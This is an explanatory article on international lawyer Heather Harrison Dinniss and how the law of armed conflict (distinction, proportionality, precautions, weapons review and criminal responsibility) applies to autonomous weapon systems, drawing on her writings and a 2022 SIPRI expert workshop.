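# Heather Harrison Dinniss on autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict

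## Who Heather Harrison Dinniss is and which rules are at issue

Heather Harrison Dinniss is an international lawyer who studies how the law of armed conflict applies to new military technology, chiefly cyber warfare, autonomous weapons and the technical enhancement of soldiers. She joined the Swedish Defence University in Stockholm in 2011. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets on their own once a person has switched them on. Lawyers and governments have argued for over a decade about whether armed forces can use them lawfully, when human judgement is required, and who is responsible when such a weapon kills unlawfully. Harrison Dinniss has listed autonomous weapons among her research interests since at least 2012, but she has no known signed article devoted to them, so readers have to piece together her position from scattered evidence.

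She holds a BA and an LLM from Victoria University of Wellington and a doctorate from the London School of Economics (LSE), and is a barrister and solicitor of New Zealand, according to the staff page of her research group in Stockholm, the Centre for International and Operational Law. Her thesis, *The status and use of computer network attacks in international humanitarian law* (2008), dealt with operations against computers and the information on them. She concluded that the law of armed conflict applies to such an operation if the attacker appears to intend harm and the foreseeable results include injury, death, damage or destruction. Cambridge University Press published the book she based on the thesis, *Cyber Warfare and the Laws of War*, in 2012. One chapter covers targeting and precautions in attack and another covers the law of weaponry, so she had already applied the rules at the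 centre of the autonomous weapons debate to computer attacks. Her current title is uncertain. The Humanitarian Congress Vienna's speaker biography, *Heather Harrison Dinniss* (2019), lists her as a senior lecturer. She was still at the Swedish Defence University in March 2025, but two notices of the same event that month give her different titles. The International Law Association's *The UK Launch of the Woomera Manual* (2025) uses "Professor", and the University of Adelaide's *UK Woomera Manual launch* (2025) uses "Dr".

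She has done much of her other work in groups. According to her Humanitarian Congress Vienna biography, she sat on the International Law Association's study group on cyber terrorism from 2014 to 2016 and took part in two successive projects to write a manual of the law on military uses of outer space. She was a core expert on the later project, which produced the Woomera Manual, published by Oxford University Press in 2024. More than 50 people took part, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Woomera Manual and Military Space Activities and Operations*. The University of Adelaide's *Drafting The Woomera Manual* explains that they contributed in a personal capacity and confined themselves to the law as it stands. A rule in such a manual is therefore the group's reading of existing law and weak evidence of what any one member would have written alone. The same caution applies to her group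 work on autonomous weapons.

Her public record on those weapons is thin, and it is of three kinds:

- Her own publications and talks, which deal mainly with neighbouring technologies. The Centre for International and Operational Law (2017), for example, reported a seminar talk she gave on military human enhancement.
- Her attendance at an expert workshop in 2022, which belongs to the background of a report on autonomous weapons that SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, published in March 2023.
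- Her membership of a group that advised the Swedish government on autonomous weapons.

Of these sources, the ones she signed are the best evidence of what she thinks. A workshop report gives only the general direction of a discussion among many people, and a seat on an advisory group shows only that the government wanted her advice.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing how armed conflict is fought, does not explicitly mention autonomous weapon systems (AWS). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works to promote and strengthen IHL, gives a widely used definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025. It defines an AWS as a weapon system that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention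 after a person activates it. Several states share this understanding. The ICRC also argues in the paper for a new treaty, so its readings of existing law are those of a participant in the debate, and no source shows that Harrison Dinniss adopts them.

The weapon's sensors measure features of its surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal. Software or a simpler trigger compares the reading with a "target profile", a general description of a type of target, and a match sets off the strike. The person who activates the system chooses the profile, the place and the time window, but not the particular thing the weapon will hit, and probably does not know in advance what that will be.

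A defensive example is a close-in weapon system, which protects a ship or a base by shooting down incoming missiles, often too fast for a person to aim, while an operator watches and can call off the engagement. An offensive example is a loitering munition built to attack radars. It circles over an area until it detects a signal that fits its profile, then dives on the source. Its user knows that it will attack a radar, but not which one or when. Only some loitering munitions work this way. If an operator picks the target and the munition only steers itself there, the definition does not cover it, because autonomy in navigating or in locking on to an already chosen target does not make a weapon an AWS. The definition also excludes software that only advises a human decision-maker.

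A weapon can be autonomous without using artificial intelligence. The ICRC treats landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because they explode when somebody steps on them. It says armed forces today typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator supervising in real time. The harder legal questions arise when these weapons are used against other targets, near civilians or without that supervision.

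### Three rules on attacks, and whom they bind

The rules that matter most are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and applies to international armed conflicts. The ICRC also considers each of them part of customary law, which binds states that never joined the Protocol.

The rule of **distinction** in Article 48 requires "the Parties to the conflict" to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against the military side. Article 51 protects civilians from attack unless, and only for as long as, they take a direct part in hostilities. Article 52 protects objects unless they are military objectives, which means that they make an effective contribution to military action by their nature, location, purpose or use, and that their destruction, capture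 or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The core prohibitions in Articles 51 and 52 don't name a particular actor. They bind the warring parties and, through them, the people who fight on their behalf.

Both halves of the rule depend on facts that can change quickly. A tank remains a military objective because of its nature, but a civilian lorry that an army has borrowed to carry troops is one only while the army is using it. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon triggered by the signature of an enemy submarine type, which a merchant ship is unlikely to set off. It compares this with a weapon triggered by the kind of utility truck that soldiers have taken over, which civilians fleeing in similar trucks could easily set off. People are even harder to classify than objects, because a soldier can within seconds surrender, fall unconscious or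 be badly wounded, and so become *hors de combat* (out of the fight) and no longer a lawful target. A soldier laying down a rifle may also look much like one about to raise it when viewed through a sensor.

The rule of **proportionality** bans an attack expected to cause incidental civilian harm that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 51(5)(b) of the Protocol lists such an attack as a form of indiscriminate attack, and Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to refrain from launching one. The test is what the attacker could expect beforehand, so a terrible result does not by itself prove a violation, and a reckless decision is not excused because it happened to cause little harm.

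Both sides of the comparison can change. Expected harm includes foreseeable indirect effects, such as those of damage to a city's infrastructure, and it depends heavily on where and when the strike falls, which the user of an AWS may not know. Military advantage changes as the battle does. States have long disagreed about what to measure it against, and several, including the United Kingdom, France and Germany, hold that the advantage is that of the attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this within limits. If an army sends loitering munitions against a set of radars to break an air-defence system, it may weigh each strike in light of that larger aim. If several strikes have no such connection, the user has to justify each one separately.

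**Precautions in attack.** Article 57 begins with a general duty of constant care to spare civilians in military operations, and then sets out what this involves:

- do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives;
- choose weapons and tactics that avoid incidental civilian harm, or at least minimise it;
- refrain from launching an attack that would be disproportionate;
- call off or pause an attack once it emerges that the target is civilian or protected, or that the civilian harm would be excessive;
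- give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it;
- where several objectives offer a similar advantage, attack the one that endangers civilians least.

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. The Protocol expressly gives "those who plan or decide upon an attack" the duties to verify, to choose means carefully and to refrain. It does not specify who bears the other duties, including the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. That duty would lose much of its purpose if it bound only those at headquarters, and the ICRC holds those who carry out attacks responsible for precautions, as well as those who plan and order them.

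The ICRC concludes from this wording that humans must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot hand that judgement to a machine, although machines may carry out technical tasks along the way. The text supports this strongly, because only people plan and decide in the Protocol's sense. But identifying who bears a duty does not settle how much that person may rely on a device to fulfil it. A gunner already relies on a fuse and a guidance system. The current disagreement is over how much a person can rely on such devices before they are no longer making the assessment the rule requires.

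Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, but it does not settle whether an AWS attack begins when someone activates the system or when the system finds a target, and views differ. The ICRC counts each engagement of a specific person or object as an attack that begins at activation, since that is the last moment at which a human assessment is certain to be possible. On this reading, the user must be satisfied before activation that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, over the whole area and for the whole time that it is active. In practice, nobody can do that without tight limits on targets, area and duration. This reading also affects the choice of weapon, because the duty of precaution may require the attacker to use another available weapon if it would let a person step in before the strike and so reduce civilian harm.

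### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

An ordinary rifle is a lawful weapon, and it remains lawful even if a soldier commits a crime by shooting a prisoner with it. A chemical weapon is different because the law forbids its use even against an enemy tank crew with no civilians nearby. People debating autonomous weapons often fail to distinguish between the unlawful use of a weapon and a weapon that is itself unlawful.

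A weapon can be unlawful in itself because a treaty bans it by name or type, as with chemical and biological weapons, or because it is of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. A third ground, that the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, is the most important for AWS. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if users cannot direct it at a specific military objective, or cannot limit its effects as IHL requires. The ICRC applies a strict test, under which a weapon must be capable of lawful use in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. It concludes that an AWS fails this test if its workings keep a user from understanding, predicting or explaining what it will do, because activating it amounts to firing blind. It also considers machine-learning systems likely to be indiscriminate by nature if their behaviour can change after launch in ways that the user could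 not foresee.

An attack with a lawful weapon is unlawful if the weapon is used in the wrong setting. Article 51(4) bans indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks not directed at a specific military objective and attacks using means that "cannot be directed" at one or whose effects the attacker cannot limit. This rule is often confused with the test for indiscriminate weapons because their wording overlaps, but the weapons test covers the whole range of a weapon's normal use, while Article 51(4) covers a particular attack. Suppose a commander activates an AWS that recognises a certain type of troop carrier. The attack may be lawful in an empty desert, but the ICRC would call it indiscriminate on a road where similar civilian vehicles could be expected to set off the weapon.

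Before a state fields a weapon, it assesses whether the weapon is unlawful in itself, through a legal check known as weapons review. The commander and others involved in an attack are responsible for judging whether a particular use is unlawful. Their role also raises the worry about an "accountability gap", in which no person can be held criminally responsible for an unlawful death.

For the same reason, an objection to AWS may apply to only some of their uses. If a machine cannot reliably recognise surrender, that is a serious reason not to send it after infantry, but hardly a reason not to use it against incoming missiles. To conclude that the weapon itself is unlawful, one must also show that its normal uses include situations where it will fail. The ICRC does not say that existing law already bans every AWS aimed at people. It finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations"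 in which such use would not carry a significant risk of violations, and it asks states to agree on a treaty banning it. A lawyer could share all the ICRC's doubts about particular uses and still hold that many autonomous weapons are lawful.

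## Her publications and talks on new weapons, legal review and responsibility

Harrison Dinniss's closest known public talk to the subject of autonomous weapons was in Sanremo, Italy, on 5 September 2019. *Declino del fattore umano nei conflitti armati?* (2019), the programme of a round table that the International Institute of Humanitarian Law held with the ICRC, lists her as speaking on artificial intelligence (AI) in military decision-making and the limits that IHL places on it in targeting and detention. Her title implies that existing law sets such limits, but does not indicate where she thinks they lie. The institute later announced the published proceedings in *Publication of the Proceedings of the 2019 Sanremo Round Table*.

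In that morning's session on autonomous weapons, Richard Moyes of Article 36, a campaign group that shares its name with the treaty provision on weapons review, and Michael Meier, a lawyer for the US Army, discussed how much human control a scenario with such weapons would require. Harrison Dinniss spoke in an afternoon session on AI in general. Software that only recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon, but the two raise overlapping legal problems, and SIPRI (2025) compares their use in targeting.

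She had also sat on a panel in Vienna on 29 March that year. The organisers, not Harrison Dinniss, wrote in the Humanitarian Congress Vienna's *International Law in Tomorrow's Wars* (2019) that autonomous weapons raise legal and ethical questions, "in particular the degree of human control required", and asked whether IHL had kept up. VCDNP's *Angela Kane on International Law in Tomorrow's Wars* (2019), a notice from a Vienna disarmament centre, confirms that Harrison Dinniss took part but covers only the remarks of the centre's own fellow on Syria and chemical weapons.

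### Which technologies need a weapons review

Her most useful signed work on these topics is an article about a related subject. *Soldier 2.0* (Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner, 2016) examines how the law applies to soldiers whose abilities are technically enhanced by drugs that ward off sleep, implants that link a brain to a machine, and artificial limbs or exoskeletons. She wrote it jointly with Jann Kleffner, who headed her research centre. The article mentions autonomous weapons only in a footnote, which cites an Israeli statement at a 2016 Geneva meeting as evidence that states outside Additional Protocol I also review new weapons.

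Article 36 of the Protocol applies to a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States, which has not joined the Protocol, reviews weapons as a matter of policy. Whether a new device needs a review at all depends on three terms, which Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner define from military manuals and earlier scholarship:

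- A *weapon* is something for use in combat that can injure or kill people, or damage or destroy objects.
- *Means of warfare* is a wider term. It also takes in the systems and platforms that forces employ for attack, and the associated equipment that directly delivers force.
- *Methods of warfare* are activities designed to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity. They include general types of operation, such as bombing, as well as specific tactics.

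The two lawyers then apply these definitions to the technology rather than the soldier. A stimulant for a state's own troops is not a weapon, because the drug itself does not injure the enemy. An artificial arm that can fire a munition or work as a stun gun may well be one. A brain implant for flying an armed drone is a means of warfare, because it forms part of a weapon system. Any enhancement can also count as a method of warfare once it becomes an integral part of how forces conduct offensive operations. The state must then review it, even if the enhancement itself could not hurt anyone.

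They disagree with writers who have suggested that the enhanced soldier is a weapon, because one can still distinguish the person from the equipment. They accept that later technology may make this harder.

An AWS clearly counts as a weapon under these definitions, since it can kill and destroy. How they apply to its components has to be partly inferred. Target-recognition software inside a loitering munition seems similar to the drone pilot's implant because it is part of a system for attack, so it needs a review as a means of warfare. Software that only advises an officer is harder to classify. It delivers no force, but it could count as a method if a military built its way of attacking around it.

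Hughes (2020), in *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, describes AWS as acting both as weapons and as fighters, and sees a challenge to rules written for humans to apply. Under the distinction Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner draw between people and equipment, an AWS would most naturally count as equipment however cleverly it behaved, and the duties of a fighter would stay with people. They do not draw that conclusion themselves.

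Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner are more explicit about how to judge a weapon once a review is under way, at least under the ban on superfluous injury and unnecessary suffering. They think the better view is to look at the weapon's intended design and normal effects, rather than every possible effect. Suppose a state designs a weapon to stop enhanced soldiers, and it would cause needless suffering if fired at an ordinary one. The weapon would be lawful on their view, but unlawful if the reviewer counted every possible effect. They add a caution from the weapons lawyer William Boothby that if a weapon will necessarily blind people in the circumstances for which a state bought it, the state will struggle to show that it was not designed to blind.

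This approach, if applied to an AWS, would come close to the ICRC's test of normal or expected use. But the passage is only modest evidence of how Harrison Dinniss would review an AWS, because it concerns the suffering of combatants and the main worry about AWS is the danger to civilians.

Reviewing such systems is also difficult in practice. In *New Technologies Symposium*, Liivoja reviews a 2018 book that Boothby edited and Harrison Dinniss contributed to. Liivoja observes that a traditional review assesses a weapon "in the abstract – as a gadget". That approach does not work if a soldier steers the weapon by thought, because performance then varies with the soldier. Liivoja asks whether testing one user would be enough or reviewers would need a representative sample. An AWS raises a similar sampling problem, though the variation comes mainly from its surroundings and software. Recognition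 software that does well on a desert range may do badly in a snowbound town. Delegates at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons discussed the challenges of such reviews in 2019, according to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*.

### Machines that help or hinder human judgement

Several passages in *Soldier 2.0* deal with technology that comes between a soldier and the facts, though the paper has no theory of machine judgement. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner start from the fact that modern forces receive far more data than people can absorb. They cite an estimate that the flow of data across the US armed forces grew by 1,600 percent after the 11 September 2001 attacks. More data can make targeting more accurate and reduce civilian harm, but it can also overwhelm people. US officials who examined a helicopter attack that killed 23 Afghan civilians found that information overload was an underlying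 cause.

Researchers were therefore working on ways to help soldiers cope, including displays that monitor brain activity and detect a threat before the wearer consciously notices it. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner argue that if these succeed, they will change what counts as a feasible precaution. The duty to verify targets stays the same, but a soldier with better equipment can do more to meet it. They note that most states do not think the law obliges them to acquire such technology, but a state that already has it must use it when feasible. On this point they cite a passage in Harrison Dinniss's 2012 book on cyber warfare, which treats the choice of weapons as a feasible precaution.

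One could argue from the duty of precaution that commanders might have to use an autonomous weapon if their state owned one that told tanks from buses more reliably than its crews could. The ICRC argues that the same duty can favour a weapon that lets a person step in, which would count against AWS. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner do not discuss either argument.

They are warier of technology that removes information. Developers were working on systems to filter data for soldiers, and German software could reportedly delete objects from a person's view through smart glasses or contact lenses. They write that states may be tempted to remove "extraneous" information so that overloaded troops can concentrate. They raise this mainly as a problem for the soldier's freedom to receive information. But a soldier cannot weigh the danger to civilians whom the software has deleted from view, and they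 add that filtering will affect the soldier's ability to comply with the rules on precautions and proportionality.

This passage is the part of the article most directly relevant to human control. An operator who supervises an AWS through a screen also sees what the designers chose to show, so human supervision would not be enough if the display left out facts that the law requires the operator to consider. This goes only slightly beyond the article's argument, because the concern about filtered data applies whether the filter is in a lens or a control station.

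They are generally fairly open to technology. Drugs that suppress fear or the desire for revenge might help soldiers obey the law. But the law that lets a soldier kill an enemy also requires humane treatment as soon as that enemy is wounded or captured, and they urge caution about anything that interferes with a soldier's ability to switch from one to the other. An AWS has no compassion to lose, so the only concern that applies to it is whether the machine, or someone watching it, can recognise that an enemy is out of the fight.

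They conclude that the legal implications of enhancement, "as with many other military technologies", depend on its design and use and are not inherent in developing and fielding it. Read literally, this is hard to reconcile with the idea that autonomy alone makes a weapon unlawful. But the remark is about many technologies, and they do not name AWS among them. It also does not rule out support for a new treaty, since a lawyer can think existing law permits a weapon and still want states to ban it.

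Harrison Dinniss returned to enhancement in a chapter she wrote alone for Boothby's book, *New Technologies and the Law in War and Peace*. Boothby wrote the chapter on autonomous technologies himself. By Liivoja's account, her chapter draws on her earlier publications and points out ways in which technology can help soldiers comply with the law. She also suggests that lawyers should analyse existing regulation before assuming that a new technology needs new rules. Another contributor, Ioana Maria Puscas, called for stricter regulation of enhancement. Harrison Dinniss's chapter seems to change little of substance from her earlier work, but it states in her own name a method that *Soldier 2.0* had left implicit. Lawyers who follow that method could still find the existing rules on AWS inadequate.

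### Who is responsible when technology shapes an act

The last part of *Soldier 2.0* deals with enhanced soldiers who break the law. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner begin their discussion of individual liability with Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court. Under Article 30, a person is criminally liable only for acts committed with intent and knowledge, unless a more specific rule applies. The accused must have meant to engage in the conduct. If the crime also includes a consequence, such as a death, the accused must have meant to cause it or been aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

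Technology that takes over a soldier's body can negate intent. If an intruder hacks a soldier's exoskeleton and makes it strike a prisoner, the soldier has a defence much like automatism, the plea that an action was involuntary. Researchers at the University of Washington have already let one person control a colleague's hand movements over the internet, and that hand could have been on a trigger. A soldier controlled in this way would lack intent if the controller's will could overrule the soldier's own.

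An implant that sharpens or filters the senses also changes what its user is aware of, and a court would have to take that into account. To be held responsible for attacking a person who is out of the fight, the attacker must have been aware that the person could no longer take part in combat, but need not have reached the correct legal view of that person's status. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner ask what it means to "know" something when a machine feeds data to the brain, but leave the question open.

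A soldier might also claim that an enhancement had the effect of intoxication or a mental defect. Either condition excuses a crime only if it destroyed the soldier's capacity to understand that the conduct was unlawful or to control it. A lesser impairment can at most reduce the sentence. Intoxication also does not excuse a soldier who became intoxicated voluntarily while knowing, or disregarding, the risk of committing a crime. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner doubt that taking a drug is always voluntary in a military hierarchy, where a pilot who refuses may not be allowed to fly the mission.

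A state, by contrast, is responsible for a wrongful act if the act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. What its soldiers do in their official capacity is attributable to it even if they exceed their orders. State responsibility does not generally require intent or fault, but a particular obligation may. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, so if an enhancement had destroyed the soldiers' ability to form that intent, it would be impossible to establish the breach. By this reasoning, technology that impairs a soldier's mind can sometimes prevent the state, as well as the soldier, from being held responsible.

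### The accountability gap for autonomous weapons

Suppose an operator launches an autonomous weapon system over a valley to destroy troop carriers, and it hits a bus. The operator meant to launch the weapon but not to kill the passengers. Article 30 of the Rome Statute would require a prosecutor to show more than awareness of a risk to convict the operator of intentionally attacking civilians.

An example with invented figures shows how much this depends on the facts. If tests found that the weapon picks the wrong vehicle in one strike out of fifty, an operator who launches a single munition knows of a 2% chance of error, which is far from knowing that civilians will die in the ordinary course of events. An operator who launches two hundred can expect about four errors, and the chance of at least one is about 98% if the errors are independent. A prosecutor would then have a much stronger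 case on the operator's awareness. The crime of launching a disproportionate attack would still be hard to prove, because the accused must have known that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive.

The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia demanded less in the *Galić* case, holding that a person can attack civilians "wilfully" through recklessness. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on which court hears the case.

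Programmers are usually even harder to convict. They may have written the code years earlier, in peacetime, as part of a large team, without knowing where it would be used, and nobody may have intended a flaw in the software. Conviction is easier if a programmer knowingly designs the system to attack civilians, which is recognizably a crime without any theory of autonomous weapons.

Command responsibility gets round the problem only if a subordinate has committed a crime, though the commander need not have intended it. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable if they knew or should have known that forces under their effective control were committing crimes, or were about to, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. A machine has no intent, so it cannot commit a crime, and punishing it would achieve nothing. Commanders can still be liable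 for crimes committed by the people who operate the weapon, but if the operators have committed none, the doctrine does not apply.

One reply is that people decide to launch the weapon and the law already regulates that decision, so it is a mistake to look for a guilty machine. A commander who releases an AWS among civilians without doing what is feasible to verify its targets breaches the duty of precaution at that moment, whatever the software does later. Digital Watch reported that speakers at the 2019 Geneva session argued that responsibility for using a weapon exists regardless of how autonomous it is.

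The other reply is that the state remains responsible. The Asser Institute's *Retaining human responsibility in the development and use of autonomous weapon systems* presents state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility as the two main legal frameworks. It summarises a 2022 report that Bo, Bruun and Boulanin wrote for SIPRI. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a warring party responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces, including launching an AWS.

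Both replies are sound, but neither fully closes the gap as its proponents define it. A breach of IHL is not always a war crime, and compensation from a state does not put any individual on trial. The gap remains where an operator or commander was careless but not criminally so.

Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner's reasoning supports some of these steps better than others. Article 30 is the same for every accused, so their account of intent and knowledge applies directly to an AWS operator. Their hacking example applies almost as directly, since an operator whose weapon an enemy hijacks after launch did not intend what the weapon then did. Their point about filtered perception would let a court ask what the operator could really see. The last two applications are inferences.

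Their treatment of involuntary acts and intoxication does not apply well to AWS. It deals with technology that impairs a soldier's mind, whereas an AWS operator may be clear-headed but have no part in the final choice of target. The rule on voluntary intoxication is a looser parallel, since it holds people responsible for an earlier decision to take a known risk. But that rule only removes an excuse, and the prosecutor must still prove intent.

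Their account of state responsibility fits AWS well, because most of it is general law. Their warning about obligations that contain a mental element would also matter. A state might argue that it never "directed" an attack at the bus, because no person chose the bus. That argument would be harder to make about precautions, where the test is whether the state's people did what was feasible. They also hold that a state that supplies enhancements to another state is responsible for the recipient's violations only if it knew specifically of the wrongful acts to come. If the same standard applies to exports of autonomous weapons, sellers would rarely be responsible for what their customers do. They do not discuss command responsibility, where the gap is most distinctive.

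One of their examples suggests another way to deal with carelessness. In 2002 a US pilot in Afghanistan mistook Canadian troops on a firing exercise for Taliban fighters and bombed them, killing four and wounding eight. The two pilots involved had taken amphetamines and said their superiors had told them to. The military authorities rejected that defence and held both men responsible for failing to follow standard procedures and the rules of engagement. Such disciplinary proceedings do not require proof of a war crime, so an army could use them against an operator who ignored limits it had set beforehand on where, when and against what an AWS may be used.

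## The 2022 expert workshop on what the targeting rules require of people

On 10 and 11 November 2022 Harrison Dinniss took part in a workshop in Stockholm on how IHL applies to autonomous weapons. SIPRI brought together 27 legal experts from governments, international organisations and academia. In *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) drew on the discussion and on proposals that states had submitted in Geneva. They asked what IHL permits people to leave to a machine, which autonomous weapons or uses it prohibits, and what it requires of the people involved. The British Foreign Office paid for the project, and the United Kingdom is one of the states whose legal position they describe. Bruun, Bo and Goussac take sole responsibility for the report's views.

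In their report, Bruun and colleagues thank 25 experts by name, including Harrison Dinniss, but do not identify which opinions were hers. The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so they attribute opinions to "a handful" or "most" of the participants. They also mention that the room was small, that some smaller governments could not spare a legal adviser, and that everyone had to work in English.

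They report that all participants agreed, or seemed to agree, on three points:

- Autonomous weapons add to human decisions to use force and do not replace them.
- People must keep some agency in those decisions, so a state cannot fully automate the way it meets its IHL obligations.
- IHL prohibits an AWS that is "predictably unpredictable", such as one that attacks everything that moves.

If the authors judged the participants' views correctly, Harrison Dinniss shared these views. This inference is tentative, because a silent participant can easily be mistaken for one who agrees. The three points also commit her to little, since a lawyer who considers most autonomous weapons lawful could accept them, as could one who wants a treaty against many of them.

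### What each rule lets a machine do

Bruun and colleagues found broad agreement that IHL does not prohibit people from using autonomous functions to inform, support and carry out parts of a targeting decision. Participants gave four reasons why this use must have limits. First, some duties expressly address people. Second, nobody can hold a machine accountable, or as one participant put it, "the law does not bite on machines". Third, some rules require judgements about values and context that technical indicators arguably cannot capture. The fourth and most disputed reason was the Martens Clause, which preserves the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

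The participants disagreed about whether the limits are technical or legal. Technical limits will shrink as sensors and software improve, whereas a legal limit would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. Some participants thought the current limits were only technical.

**Distinction.** Most participants thought an AWS could identify objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, more reliably than a bridge or public building that is a military objective only because of its location or use. One participant thought it mattered more whether engineers can translate a target into technical indicators. The group also discussed the rule that soldiers, when in doubt, must presume a person is a civilian. Engineers might be able to program a form of doubt into a weapon, so that it does not fire when a reading is ambiguous. Most participants, if not all, would accept this only as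 a safeguard in addition to a human evaluation.

The experts disagreed about what it means to direct an attack at a "specific military objective". Lawyers have traditionally taken this to mean one person or object that the attacker has identified, but the user of an AWS chooses only a type of target. Some experts thought a class of objects could be specific enough. Others pointed out that Article 51(5)(a) of Additional Protocol I forbids attackers from bombarding several clearly separate objectives in a town as if they were one, which might rule out a weapon programmed to attack several distinct targets on one mission. The strictest view, that the objective must be one particular target, would rule out almost any weapon that selects its own targets.

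Participants also disagreed about weapons that keep learning after launch. At least a handful considered these weapons indiscriminate by nature, because nobody can assess behaviour that changes after testing. A few replied that learning could make a weapon more reliable if the state had tested and reviewed that capability beforehand.

A few states and experts saw no legal obstacle to using software to calculate parts of the proportionality comparison, such as the expected loss of civilian life. Several participants pointed out that users would have to express in numbers the value they give to different factors. An early calculation can also go out of date, and Bruun and colleagues note that states have not yet explained how far in advance a user may make it.

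Participants accepted that the duty to take precautions in attack may fall on several people in a chain of command. They disagreed about whether someone must be able to intervene during the attack. Some argued that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack requires states to design weapons that allow intervention. Others saw built-in fail-safes as features for a commander to weigh when choosing a weapon. On that view, a weapon that nobody can recall may still be lawful in limited circumstances.

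### What the user must know, and when the attack begins

The participants thought that the user of an AWS should know at least six things:

- which categories of people or objects the weapon could strike in its area and period of operation;
- what will influence whether and when it strikes;
- which features of the surroundings could affect how it works;
- how and when the user can interact with it;
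- the facts that bear on whether the attack is lawful;
- the risk that it will malfunction or misidentify a target.

Several participants thought it unrealistic to demand deep knowledge of the programming as well. But how much the user needs to know may depend on the software. An algorithm that recommends actions requires more understanding than one that only describes past data.

No one expected users to be certain of the result. Some participants and states proposed that a user must be "reasonably certain" of a weapon's effects, but IHL sets no maximum failure rate. States and experts seemed to agree that an unintended strike does not violate IHL if nobody intended or foresaw the error and the attacking side took enough care, though Bruun and colleagues add that the standard of care is unclear. The sixth item on the list makes this defence harder to use, because a user who knows a weapon's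 error rate has foreseen that it will make some errors, though not which ones.

The start of an attack matters because each new attack requires a fresh legal assessment and precautions. Bruun and colleagues write that an attack arguably starts as early as when the activated weapon begins comparing sensor data with its target profile, or as late as when it applies force. Some participants said that "every shot is an attack". The United States has argued that a single firing may be only part of an attack, and that activation alone may not be an attack.

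Suppose a munition can make ten strikes. If each strike is a separate attack, the user needs to be satisfied about all ten, and may have to decide before knowing what any of the targets will be. If the ten strikes form one attack, the user can assess them together. The duty to take constant care to spare civilians applies either way, because it covers military operations as a whole.

### A worked example

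Bruun and colleagues recommend that states test their interpretations on concrete scenarios, because many of the answers depend on context. The following illustrative scenario uses invented figures.

A munition searches an area that contains 10 military and 990 civilian vehicles. It correctly recognises 95% of the military vehicles and mistakes 1% of the civilian ones for military vehicles. On average it will flag 9.5 military vehicles (95% of 10) and 9.9 civilian ones (1% of 990), so about 51% of the vehicles it flags are civilian. Yet it classifies almost 99% of all the vehicles correctly, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate. This happens because civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many errors.

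Each of the limits that lawyers propose changes this result in a different way:

- *Area.* The user confines the weapon to a sector that holds all 10 military vehicles but only 40 civilian ones.
- *Time.* Suppose the military vehicles are parked and the civilian ones drive through at a rate of 90 an hour, so that 990 pass in 11 hours. The user switches the weapon on for only 20 minutes, during which 30 pass.
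- *Target type.* The user narrows the profile to tanks. Four of the military vehicles are tanks, and the weapon still recognises 95% of them, but it now mistakes only one civilian vehicle in 10,000 for a target.

| Use of the weapon | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51.0% |
| Smaller area | 9.5 | 0.4 | 4.0% |
| Shorter time | 9.5 | 0.3 | 3.1% |
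| Tanks only | 3.8 | 0.1 | 2.5% |

The software does not improve in the second and third cases. The user has only reduced the number of civilian vehicles it can misidentify. In the last case the weapon makes fewer mistakes, but it also does not attack six military vehicles that the army may have wanted to destroy.

These figures don't settle whether the attack is lawful, because IHL contains no threshold to compare them with. Even in the smaller area, there is about a one-in-three chance that the weapon will flag at least one civilian vehicle, if its errors are independent. The ICRC might still call the attack indiscriminate because the user could expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes, while a lawyer who compares the weapon with artillery might accept the attack as lawful.

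The percentages are even less useful for judging proportionality. They count vehicles, but a civilian vehicle may be an empty tractor or a full bus. They also leave out people standing near a tank that the weapon correctly identifies. They don't measure the military advantage either, which could be large if the tanks are about to break through a defensive line and small if their crews have abandoned them. Even with all this information, somebody would have to decide whether the expected harm was excessive, and the law provides no formula for weighing lives against military advantage.

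### Must a person make the judgement?

The ICRC holds that people cannot delegate this judgement to a machine, mainly because the legal status of a target can depend on facts that a sensor does not register. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain remains protected from attack. If the civilian steals them to help the enemy, the theft counts as direct participation in hostilities, and soldiers may attack the civilian while that participation lasts. A white flag is also ambiguous, according to the ICRC. France and Belgium are among the states that regard it as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as a request to talk.

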